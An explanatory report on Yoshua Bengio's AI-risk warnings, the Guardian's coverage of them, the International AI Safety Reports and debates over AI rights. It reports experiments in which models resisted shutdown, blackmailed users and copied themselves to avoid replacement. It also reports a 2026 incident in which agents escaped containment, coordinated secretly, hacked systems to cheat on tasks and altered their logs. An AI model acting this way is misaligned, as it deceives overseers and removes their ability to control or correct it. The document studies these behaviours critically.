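# The Guardian's interviews with and reporting on Yoshua Bengio

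## Who is Yoshua Bengio, and why did the Guardian start reporting the warnings?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image generators. For most of his career, which began in the 1980s, he gave little thought to whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 he publicly changed his mind, and he has been warning governments, colleagues and the public ever since. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, has interviewed him. It has also reported on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of evidence that he chairs, and LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to build safer AI systems.

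### Career

Deep learning is a way of training artificial neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units loosely inspired by the brain. Training gradually adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes out rules for it to follow. David Remnick, interviewing Bengio for The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, recalled that most scientists once expected this approach to lead nowhere, but Bengio kept working on it. He took his doctorate at McGill University in 1991, worked at MIT and AT&T Bell Labs, and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. While there, he founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and was its scientific director until 2025.

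Two pieces of his research led fairly directly to the systems he now worries about. In 2003 he, Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent published a neural language model, a network that estimates which word comes next in a text. The older method counted how often each sequence of words appeared, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different ten-word sequences, so almost any long sentence would be missing from the counts. Their network learned a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, and made its predictions from those lists. It could therefore apply what it learned from sentences about cats to sentences about dogs.

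The other piece is work on translation from 2014. Translation networks then compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, so they handled long sentences poorly. Bengio, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho added a step called attention. For every word it produces, the network gives each word of the original sentence a weight and works from the weighted average. Attention gave rise to the Transformer, the network design used in large language models, as Bengio noted in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023).

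Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for this line of work. News reports routinely call all three "godfathers of AI". CBS News still used the label in November 2026, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), and added that Bengio is the most cited scientist alive. This recognition is good evidence of his influence but weaker evidence that his forecasts are right, because the three disagree. Bengio told Remnick that he and Hinton were saying the opposite of LeCun about the risk from future systems.

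### What the warnings are about

Bengio is concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and has never objected to AI in general. The newest model behind a paid ChatGPT subscription is a familiar example. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but stopped being one long ago.

He worries most about such models when developers turn them into AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as using software, with little human direction. If a user asks about a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot lists some flights, whereas an agent books one and pays for it. In 2023 Bengio pointed Remnick to an early example, Auto-GPT, which used ChatGPT to break a user's typed goal into sub-goals and then pursued them over the internet.

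Misalignment is when a system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. Most people who use chatbots have seen a mild form of it, such as warm praise for a weak business plan. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio traces this flattery to how companies train the models. They reward answers that human raters approve of, and raters often prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, so the models learn to flatter even though nobody intended it. He thinks the same mechanism may explain much worse conduct by agents. Trial-and-error training leaves a system acting as though it were still chasing rewards, and what earned the rewards can differ from what the developers intended. When he writes that a system "seeks" or "tries" something, he is describing this mechanism, not claiming that the system is conscious.

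Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A small example would be an agent that keeps deleting emails after its owner tells it to stop, when the owner has no other way to halt it. Bengio has in mind systems that could affect much more than an inbox. In an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said he preferred this term to "existential risk". People could lose control of an AI and suffer badly without dying out.

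### The change of mind

Bengio had encountered these ideas about a decade before 2023, when he supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very concerned about them. Bengio told Lovely that he "didn't really pay too much attention", because the danger seemed so remote that the benefits of AI would arrive long before it. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on with his research. The social harms that concerned him in those years were discrimination and autonomous weapons, which he thought regulation might fix. His discussions with colleagues in the social sciences led to a Montreal declaration on responsible AI in 2017–2018.

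Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio's first reaction, by his own account in the 2023 essay, was to look for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he wanted to be. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with visible progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks and had thought was missing from them. What unsettled him was that OpenAI had probably got there without any new principle, by using more computing power and longer training or better data. He had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries". He now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. (He has described the old estimate in other ways too. He told Remnick that most researchers had expected human-level AI in perhaps 50 years, and he agreed when Lovely put his own earlier range at 20 to 100. The new estimate is the same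 in both the essay and the Lovely interview.)

A shorter timeline is alarming because, as Bengio told Lovely, nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, and such AI may be five years away. He later added that even if researchers found a safe method, someone could use the same know-how and leave the safety out, whether from malice, to save money, or because they wanted to create machines with interests of their own. This is why he asks for regulation and treaties as well as research.

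It is also why he signed the pause letter. In March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Russell and Elon Musk. Bengio stressed to Remnick that the signatories had asked for a halt only to work on the most powerful systems, not to all AI research. He feared for democracies in the short term and feared loss of control in later years. In his essay he adds the practical reason that a person could use clever instructions or a little extra training to turn a harmless-looking model to malicious ends at almost no cost. That May he and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from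 AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies also signed it.

Critics called all this speculation. Bengio told Lovely that it has to be, since humanity has never gone extinct and there are no statistics to consult. In the essay he borrows a story from 1939 about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to avoid claims they cannot support and decision-makers to behave like Szilard. This seems right for precautions with small downsides, and he describes regulation as a kind of insurance policy. The argument is weaker for precautions with large downsides, such as a long halt to frontier training, because whether they are justified depends heavily on how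 likely the catastrophe is, which Bengio concedes is hard to quantify.

Bengio disputes the much-repeated report that he felt "lost" over his life's work. The BBC used the word in a headline at the end of May 2023, and Futurism's *Inventor's Remorse* quoted him from the BBC interview as saying "You could say I feel lost". Bengio denies having said this to the BBC or anyone else. He writes that he called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking", for people who had built a career and an identity on doing good. That is close to what he told TIME that August for its 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, where he called it "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his work might prove catastrophic, so the word "lost" is best left out of the story.

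### The 2026 letter to laboratory employees

By the autumn of 2026 Bengio was no longer talking mainly about the future. In his *speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) on 23 September, he told the members that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks against instructions. Two weeks later the newsletter Transformer published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), his open letter to people who work at those companies. He addressed it to the researchers he had trained "and the ones who trained on my work".

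The letter contains his bluntest account of the years before 2023. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", he writes, explaining that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. The letter says the contradiction became too much when ChatGPT came out, but the essay, which he wrote within months of the events, describes a slower change of mind over a winter and a spring, and is the better guide to the sequence. He had made part of this confession in 2023, when he told Remnick that researchers find it "more psychologically comfortable" to think their work is good for humanity.

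He now offers his own case to the employees as a reason to examine theirs, and asks those who truly put safety first to resign. He argues that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, and that the companies sometimes put shipping the next model ahead of it. He also disputes two common defences of racing: that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build more capable AI) before China does, and that each company must get there before its less scrupulous rivals. He replies that neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such AI safely, which would make it much less important who gets there first.

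He had been milder in a 2024 TIME interview, also titled *Yoshua Bengio*. Asked whether it was unethical to advance capabilities at a frontier laboratory, he called it a tricky question and said such work was acceptable if safety kept pace, though he thought it was not doing so at the leading companies. Even in the 2026 letter, he acknowledges that employees have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio also has a stake in whether they leave, since he writes in the same letter that LawZero and groups like it are short of time "and people like you".

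### The Guardian's coverage

A British government appointment probably helped make Bengio a regular subject for the Guardian. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced at the first AI Safety Summit that Bengio would lead an international scientific review of advanced AI. Bengio was now giving his warnings as chair of an official review as well as a professor. The earliest Guardian article that outside records confirm appeared on the day the full review was published. This account of the interviews relies on other outlets' reports of them.

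Interviews with Bengio:

- 30 December 2025: signs of self-preservation in AI systems, and whether AI should have rights, by Dan Milmo.
- 16 September 2026: the prospects for AI regulation, by Dan Milmo.

News reports:

- 29 January 2025: the findings of the first International AI Safety Report, by Dan Milmo.
- 3 June 2025: the launch of LawZero.

The list is surely incomplete. It has nothing from 2023 or 2024 because no outside record confirms a Guardian article about Bengio from those years, but the paper may still have covered the open letters published then.

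The Guardian interviewed Bengio in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking third parties and using fake identities. A week before the interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown in advanced AI development, with support from OpenAI, Google and Musk. According to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026), Bengio told the Guardian he was more hopeful than many others who follow the subject, "because I see the public moving". He recalled how fast governments had acted at the start of the pandemic once they saw that public safety was in danger, and thought they were nearing that point with AI. The article also says he "rejected that argument" because a slowdown would cost the companies money, but it omits the argument itself, which was presumably that the companies' call for a slowdown was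 self-serving.

On the same day he gave a darker interview to the news agency AFP. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports him saying that humanity is losing control of the technology and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, a comparison he had already made to Remnick in 2023. In the October letter, three weeks after telling the Guardian he was optimistic, he wrote that he did not believe sufficient government regulation was on track to arrive in time. These statements are compatible, since governments can be close to acting and still act too late, but he sounds more hopeful in the Guardian interview than in the letter.

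## What did the first International AI Safety Report find, and what did Bengio add?

The first full International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January 2025, found that AI was already causing several kinds of harm, mostly familiar ones such as fraud, and that evidence for more dangerous uses was growing. It described deep disagreement among experts about the worst possibility, loss of control. Bengio, as chair, added a late note about o3, a new OpenAI model. He also told the Guardian that competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was bad for safety, which was his own opinion and not one of the report's findings.

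### How the report came about

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Bengio and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and stopped adding new evidence on 5 December. They released the full review, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), in time for a summit in Paris in February 2025. It covers only general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task.

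Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Some nominees were academics, such as China's choice, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others were officials, such as the United States' choice, Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce. A separate group of researchers wrote the text, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed it. The British government helped run the project but had agreed to leave the content to the writers.

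The UN's climate panel inspired the report, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but for this report they nominated advisers and the writers had the final word. This probably made it easier to publish awkward findings, but it also means no government has committed itself to them.

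The report recommends no policies, on the grounds that governments have to decide how cautious to be and how to balance AI's risks against its benefits, which the report mostly doesn't cover. Neutrality was probably also necessary to get American and Chinese nominees onto one panel. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) wrongly describes the report as pushing for tighter regulation.

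The first International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI sometimes improves in sudden jumps. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for proof may act only after the harm has occurred. Academic cheating with AI, for instance, went from negligible to widespread within a year.

### What the experts found

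The International AI Safety Report listed scams, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images of real people as the best-established malicious uses of AI in January 2025, though nobody had reliable figures for how often they happened. It was less certain about political manipulation. AI makes persuasive text easy to produce, but only eight of the 99 fake-news studies in one review had tried to measure a direct effect. Reaching people may be the hardest part of a propaganda campaign, in which case producing text more easily changes little.

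The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons came mostly from tests and was changing quickly. In a test based on a US defence agency's competition, OpenAI's o1 model found 79% of the software vulnerabilities, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, which was four months older. But in another set of hacking exercises, models working without guidance failed every task that had taken the best human teams longer than 11 minutes. The International AI Safety Report could not determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

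Evaluators preferred o1's plans for producing biological weapons to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". Making such a weapon still took substantial resources and expertise, though. The International AI Safety Report could not fully assess the danger because much of the relevant research is secret.

The first International AI Safety Report describes everyday malfunctions, such as invented facts and biased answers, as well documented, although nobody knew exactly how widespread the harm from unreliable answers was. It describes loss of control as hypothetical. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it. Some thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it serious enough to deserve attention.

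In the loss-of-control scenarios most experts discuss, an AI system would have to be able to undermine human control and also use that ability. The International AI Safety Report could not rule out systems with this ability within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but otherwise considered them unlikely in that time.

The evidence on whether a system would use the ability was patchy. Two experiments showed misalignment on a small scale. In one, people gave an AI system feedback on its summaries without enough time to check them, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with made-up quotations. In the other, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

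Some mathematical models imply that a capable AI system with the wrong goals would usually resist oversight, because an overseer might get in the way of almost any goal. For example, a robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. The International AI Safety Report warns against relying on these results, because some of the key models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training, and because nobody can yet directly observe what "goals" an AI system has.

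The report's remaining category is systemic risk, the harm that could follow when a whole society adopts AI. The report cites an estimate that existing AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, either by helping workers or by replacing them. Some economists thought wages could fall widely within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. The report also describes growing energy and water use, copyright disputes, the dominance of a few Western countries and China in AI research, and the danger that many industries will come to rely on the same few models. It lists leaks of private data as well, although researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations.

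### Bengio's note on o3

Between the December cut-off and publication, OpenAI shared early test results for o3. Bengio responded in a "chair's note" near the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and had beaten many human experts on some of them. He added that it had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently.

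Bengio thought the method mattered as much as the scores. OpenAI's results suggested that developers could overcome some of the old limits by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes each answer more expensive, but DeepSeek's newly released R1 model showed that costs were falling. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked people to read the report's risk assessments with that in mind. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would perform on open-ended work, and he had no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

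The review had taken more than a year, but it needed a correction less than eight weeks after its cut-off. The team later began publishing updates between editions, and explained in Transformer that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

### DeepSeek and the race argument

The chair's note mentions DeepSeek only as evidence that AI is getting cheaper. Around the time of publication, Bengio also told the Guardian he was worried that DeepSeek had made the race between developers closer, and that closer races are more dangerous. This summary of his argument does not draw on the newspaper's text.

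A developer that is a year ahead of everyone else can spend three months on extra safety tests and still be first. If a rival catches up to within a month, the same three months would hand over the lead, so the developer is tempted to cut the tests short. The rival can see this and has the same reason to hurry. Each might prefer a slower race, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

He made the same point elsewhere over the following days. DESIblitz's *We’re building systems that are becoming superhuman* quotes him as saying, "When you're in an arms race, ethics and safety tend to get sidelined."

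The report itself makes a more general version of the argument that does not depend on DeepSeek. Training a leading model is very expensive (GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million), but answering one more question costs a few cents. The leading company can therefore serve a huge market cheaply, which tempts companies to cut corners on safety to take the lead. Airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut the same corners in the early days of commercial flight. The report acknowledges that it is drawing on economic theory and evidence from other industries, because direct studies of safety spending by AI companies were lacking. It also notes an opposing pressure, since a company that releases a dangerous model may lose its customers' trust.

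The weakest part of Bengio's argument is the claim about leaders. A company with a secure lead can be more cautious, but it may use the lead for something else. Bengio's own report includes one reason to expect this. If critical industries come to depend on one AI company, that company may take more risks because it expects the government to rescue it, although the evidence for this is mixed.

His point about rivals catching up was better supported. By late 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were less than a year behind the industry leaders, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

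It is harder to establish whether safety work then loses out to speed. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. They see a similar problem between countries. There are signs of this in government policy, as many democracies have moved from talking about AI risk towards optimism. Lawfare gives geopolitical competition as one cause of this shift, along with the Trump administration's influence and pressure from industry.

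But in 2025, after DeepSeek supposedly made things worse, companies also did more about safety, at least on paper. Twelve published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Nobody yet knows how well these frameworks work, and they take little effort to write. I would be more impressed by actions that required companies to give something up, and there were a few.

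Several companies took on the extra work of adding safeguards before they released new models that year, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Chinese companies were also making safety promises. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Paris summit as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. A close race might help them agree, because a developer with a large lead has little reason to bargain.

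The clearest counterexample came in November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic had close rivals, so on a strict reading of the race argument it should have kept going without a delay. The delay was short, however, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei had also called for a wider slowdown in September, as one would expect from someone who sees slowing down alone as a disadvantage.

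All this fits a modest version of Bengio's argument, in which companies are less cautious when competition is close because caution then puts them at a greater disadvantage, but not a version in which safety work collapses as soon as a rival catches up.

### How the judgements have aged

The second edition, published in February 2026, drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The panel also shrank to nominees from 29 countries, because the United States no longer had a nominee. This is a serious gap, since nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States.

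The judgement on cyberattacks changed quickly. In January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues knew of no published AI system that had broken into a real network on its own. That November, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. Bengio and his colleagues included this case in the 2026 edition, but still knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. They explained that AI systems lost track of what they were doing in long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors.

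That judgement may have held for only four months. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's Medicare health scheme in June 2026. Both editions mainly discuss cyberattacks that criminals and hostile states carry out with AI. This agent belonged to the developer, and the breach was one of a series of cases in which OpenAI's agents had misbehaved.

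The first International AI Safety Report was also too cautious about long projects. In January 2025 most experts agreed that AI could not independently carry out programming or research that takes several days, and the 2026 edition still listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do. The best systems at that point succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 25 minutes. The length of task that agents could manage had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that pace it would reach six or seven hours by the end of 2026.

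By November 2026 the list was out of date. A research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Three days of computer time is not the same as a task that takes a person three days, but specialists had failed to solve this problem for years. The 2026 list of things AI could not do had also included mathematics that needs novel insight.

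Both editions of the International AI Safety Report conclude that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, but reassuring test results were weaker evidence for that in 2026 than a year earlier. The January 2025 edition discussed, mostly as a theoretical possibility, a system that behaves well only when someone is watching. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

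## Are AI systems showing self-preservation, and should they have rights?

In experiments, some AI systems have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. This is self-preservation in the limited sense that the behaviour tends to keep a system running or unmodified, whether or not the system feels or wants anything. Bengio told the Guardian in December 2025 that such behaviour is a reason not to give AI systems rights, because people might then be unable to turn off a dangerous one. The experiments are good grounds for protecting people's ability to shut AI systems down, but much weaker grounds for refusing those systems every kind of right, since a law can protect something and still let people turn it off.

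### The December 2025 interview

Landymore's Futurism article, *AI Godfather Warns That It’s Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, quotes Bengio as saying that frontier models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings" and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". NDTV's *AI Self-Preservation?* reports that he called demands for AI rights a "huge mistake" in the same interview. He wanted technical and social guardrails as the models become more capable and act more independently.

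Landymore quotes Bengio as saying that the human brain has "real scientific properties of consciousness", which machines could copy. But Bengio objected to how people judge whether a chatbot is conscious. He said users don't care what mechanisms are at work inside it, only that it feels like an intelligent being with its own personality and goals. He expects this impression to "drive bad decisions".

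*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a research review, cites a study in which most American participants thought language models had at least some conscious experience. People who knew AI systems better were more inclined to think so. Other research in the review found that emotional language, remarks such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal past all strengthen the impression that a system is conscious. Developers can add or remove these features with a few lines of instructions, so neither the features nor a flat, mechanical tone is good evidence of whether a chatbot feels anything.

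### The experiments

Landymore links Bengio's claim to studies by Anthropic and by two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Palisade Research and Apollo Research. This account relies on other writers' short descriptions of the studies, and those descriptions give no success rates.

In Palisade's tests, several leading models, including some from Google's Gemini line, ignored unambiguous instructions to shut down. Landymore reports that Palisade saw this as evidence of "survival drives". *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The unfinished task makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that training has rewarded for finishing tasks may interfere with a shutdown because it would stop the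 task, without having a survival drive.

Anthropic tested whether models would harm people to avoid replacement. The researchers placed models in a simulated workplace and gave them information that they were about to be turned off. Anthropic's own chatbot and others sometimes responded by blackmailing a user. The models' safety training therefore did not reliably prevent such behaviour, but the test does not show how often it would occur in a real office, because the researchers chose the circumstances.

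In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio explained that an AI system in the Apollo study learns from its input files that a new version will replace it. According to Landymore, the planned replacement was more obedient, and OpenAI models tried to avoid being replaced by copying themselves elsewhere. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarizes Apollo's finding as strategic deception by a model that has a conflicting goal. The experiment therefore tells us more about what a model may do once its goal conflicts with its developers' wishes than about how often ordinary training produces such a goal.

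All three studies looked for behaviour that might be rare. Rare behaviour can still matter, since something that happens once in 100,000 tasks would happen 10,000 times in a billion. A more difficult problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. A model might behave better than usual because it has detected a test, or worse because the test resembles a story in which an AI facing deletion predictably resists, and the model continues the story.

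In the Qwen experiment, a very small model had to choose between the words KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* treats KEEP as a self-preservation-like response but warns that choosing it does not demonstrate a motive or intention. The same caution applies to the more dramatic experiments. Bengio's phrase in the interview, "signs of self-preservation", is compatible with that caution.

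### What causes the behaviour

In September 2026, Bengio set out his own explanation, which divides training into two stages. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, and its most common themes include staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances. A model that learns to continue such text also learns how characters usually respond to threats.

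The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which developers adjust the network so that behaviour they judge good becomes more likely. Bengio says developers use it to train models to reason through problems with answers that a computer can check, to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people, and to give answers that human raters approve of. Afterwards the model acts as if it were still pursuing rewards.

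Self-preservation can appear without anyone asking for it, because an agent has to stay in operation to finish its task, whatever the task is. The coffee-fetching robot in the first International AI Safety Report is an example. Researchers call a goal that serves another goal in this way an instrumental goal. Bengio expects this kind of misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models, because larger models that have trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, proposes a remedy called Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how probable statements are and pursue no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a LawZero paper, argues that training on human approval favours outputs that influence people over outputs that answer them honestly.

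Landymore thinks the behaviour probably comes from patterns in the training data and the models' well-known trouble following instructions. Bengio partly agrees, since he also attributes some of the behaviour to imitation, but they differ over whether the models also behave like goal-seekers. The cause makes little difference to someone trying to turn off a system today, but it affects what to expect next. Trouble with instructions should fade as models improve, whereas an instrumental goal should become more dangerous as they get better at planning.

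Experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could compare how often a model ignores a clear order to shut down with how often it ignores equally clear orders about something harmless, such as which language to use. If it disobeys both equally often, trouble with instructions is probably enough to explain the result. They could also vary how much shutdown would interfere with the model's task. On Bengio's account, resistance should mostly disappear once the task is finished or when another system is ready to take over. If imitation is the main cause, frightening language about deletion should affect resistance more than the state of the task does.

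It would also help to have a model decide whether one program should replace another, first in the role of the old program and then in the role of the new one. A model that favours whichever program it is playing has a bias towards itself, while one that always keeps the old program may just be cautious about software changes. Researchers published a study of this kind in 2026. In the same year, Potter and colleagues investigated cases in which models act to preserve a different model. An instinct for one's own survival would not explain that behaviour, but imitation of human loyalty might, as might Bengio's argument that agents with overlapping goals have reason to cooperate.

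The most useful evidence so far on reinforcement learning comes from questionnaires that Perez and colleagues gave to language models in 2023. Models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This favours Bengio's view that imitation is only part of the explanation, because the extra training came after the imitation stage. Larger models also expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, but that fits either explanation, since larger models are also better imitators. The models only answered questions, though, and what a model writes about shutdown may differ from what it does as an agent.

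### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking abilities, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Until then, researchers had mostly studied such misbehaviour in artificial settings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible and that the models were operating with reduced safeguards.

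In one week, 1,206 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, according to Santos Paulo's *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (2026). About 700 of them took part in the break-in, looking for information that would help them cheat on their tasks. Agents then tried to alter their activity logs to make it look as though they had followed the rules. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

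OpenAI no longer supports the early explanation that the models had simply done what it told them to do. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It calls the incident the most severe of its kind that it has found. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

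People also made serious mistakes, and being able to shut down an AI system is of little use if they don't know they need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face. Reuters reported that the company did not understand its own role until after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

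In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for TIME, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He told AFP that the central threat was agents able to get through security barriers and "enter any company", as RTL Today reported. "Preview" seems a fair word. The agents worked for days without direction, but none of these accounts describes OpenAI trying and failing to stop them, which a full loss of control would involve.

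The incident is weaker evidence for self-preservation. No account describes anyone threatening to shut the agents down, and the agents seem to have cheated to do well on their tasks. Even the attempts to alter the logs fit this explanation, since cheating usually isn't rewarded once somebody notices it. The incident therefore supports what Bengio says about rewards and about cooperation between agents more than his claim about survival.

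In his speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio asked for frontier AI to be subject to licensing and compulsory liability insurance. He also wanted developers to report all security incidents and to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. The last demand is particularly relevant to the Hugging Face case because the model most responsible had not yet been released. A safety check only before release would have come too late.

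### The argument against rights

Bengio's argument in the Guardian interview can be put in four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems may act to keep themselves running.
2. As they become more capable, people will sometimes need to shut them down to stay safe.
3. If AI systems had rights, people would not be allowed to shut them down.
4. So people should not give AI systems rights.

The experiments are enough to support the first step, which is only that systems may act this way. The second step is hard to dispute, and would be true even if no AI system ever resisted shutdown, because people also need to turn off faulty machines.

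The problem with the argument is its third step. "Rights" could mean a right to own property, protection from cruelty or a right to continued existence, and only the last has much to do with shutdown. Even a right to life has exceptions. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, an essay on the moral status of AI systems, points out that people may use force in self-defence and may restrict the movements of someone who carries a dangerous disease, if the response is proportionate to the threat. A company is a legal person, but a court can still dissolve it. AI systems also allow a compromise that has no human equivalent. A law could let a developer switch a system off immediately but require the developer to keep the files so that someone could restart it later.

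Bengio has made the point more carefully elsewhere. In a Science article quoted in the essay, he and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino write that a legal right to survive could leave people with fewer lawful ways to shut down a dangerous class of AI systems. This is much easier to defend than the claim that shutdown would be illegal. An exception for emergencies works only if someone can establish the emergency in time, and a legal dispute over a few minutes of an agent's actions could last weeks. The essay accepts that a right to survival could interfere with safety, and that a duty to respond proportionately would leave less margin for error with powerful agents. These are good reasons to be very wary of a right to continued operation, but not of every legal protection.

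The same essay argues that refusing rights also has risks, because a misaligned system without any right to self-preservation might be less likely to cooperate with people. This fits Bengio's reasoning about instrumental goals, since a system that expects permanent deletion has more to gain from resisting than one that expects a pause. The essay also warns that some future systems may really be conscious and have interests comparable to those of humans, in which case denying them even limited protection could be severe mistreatment.

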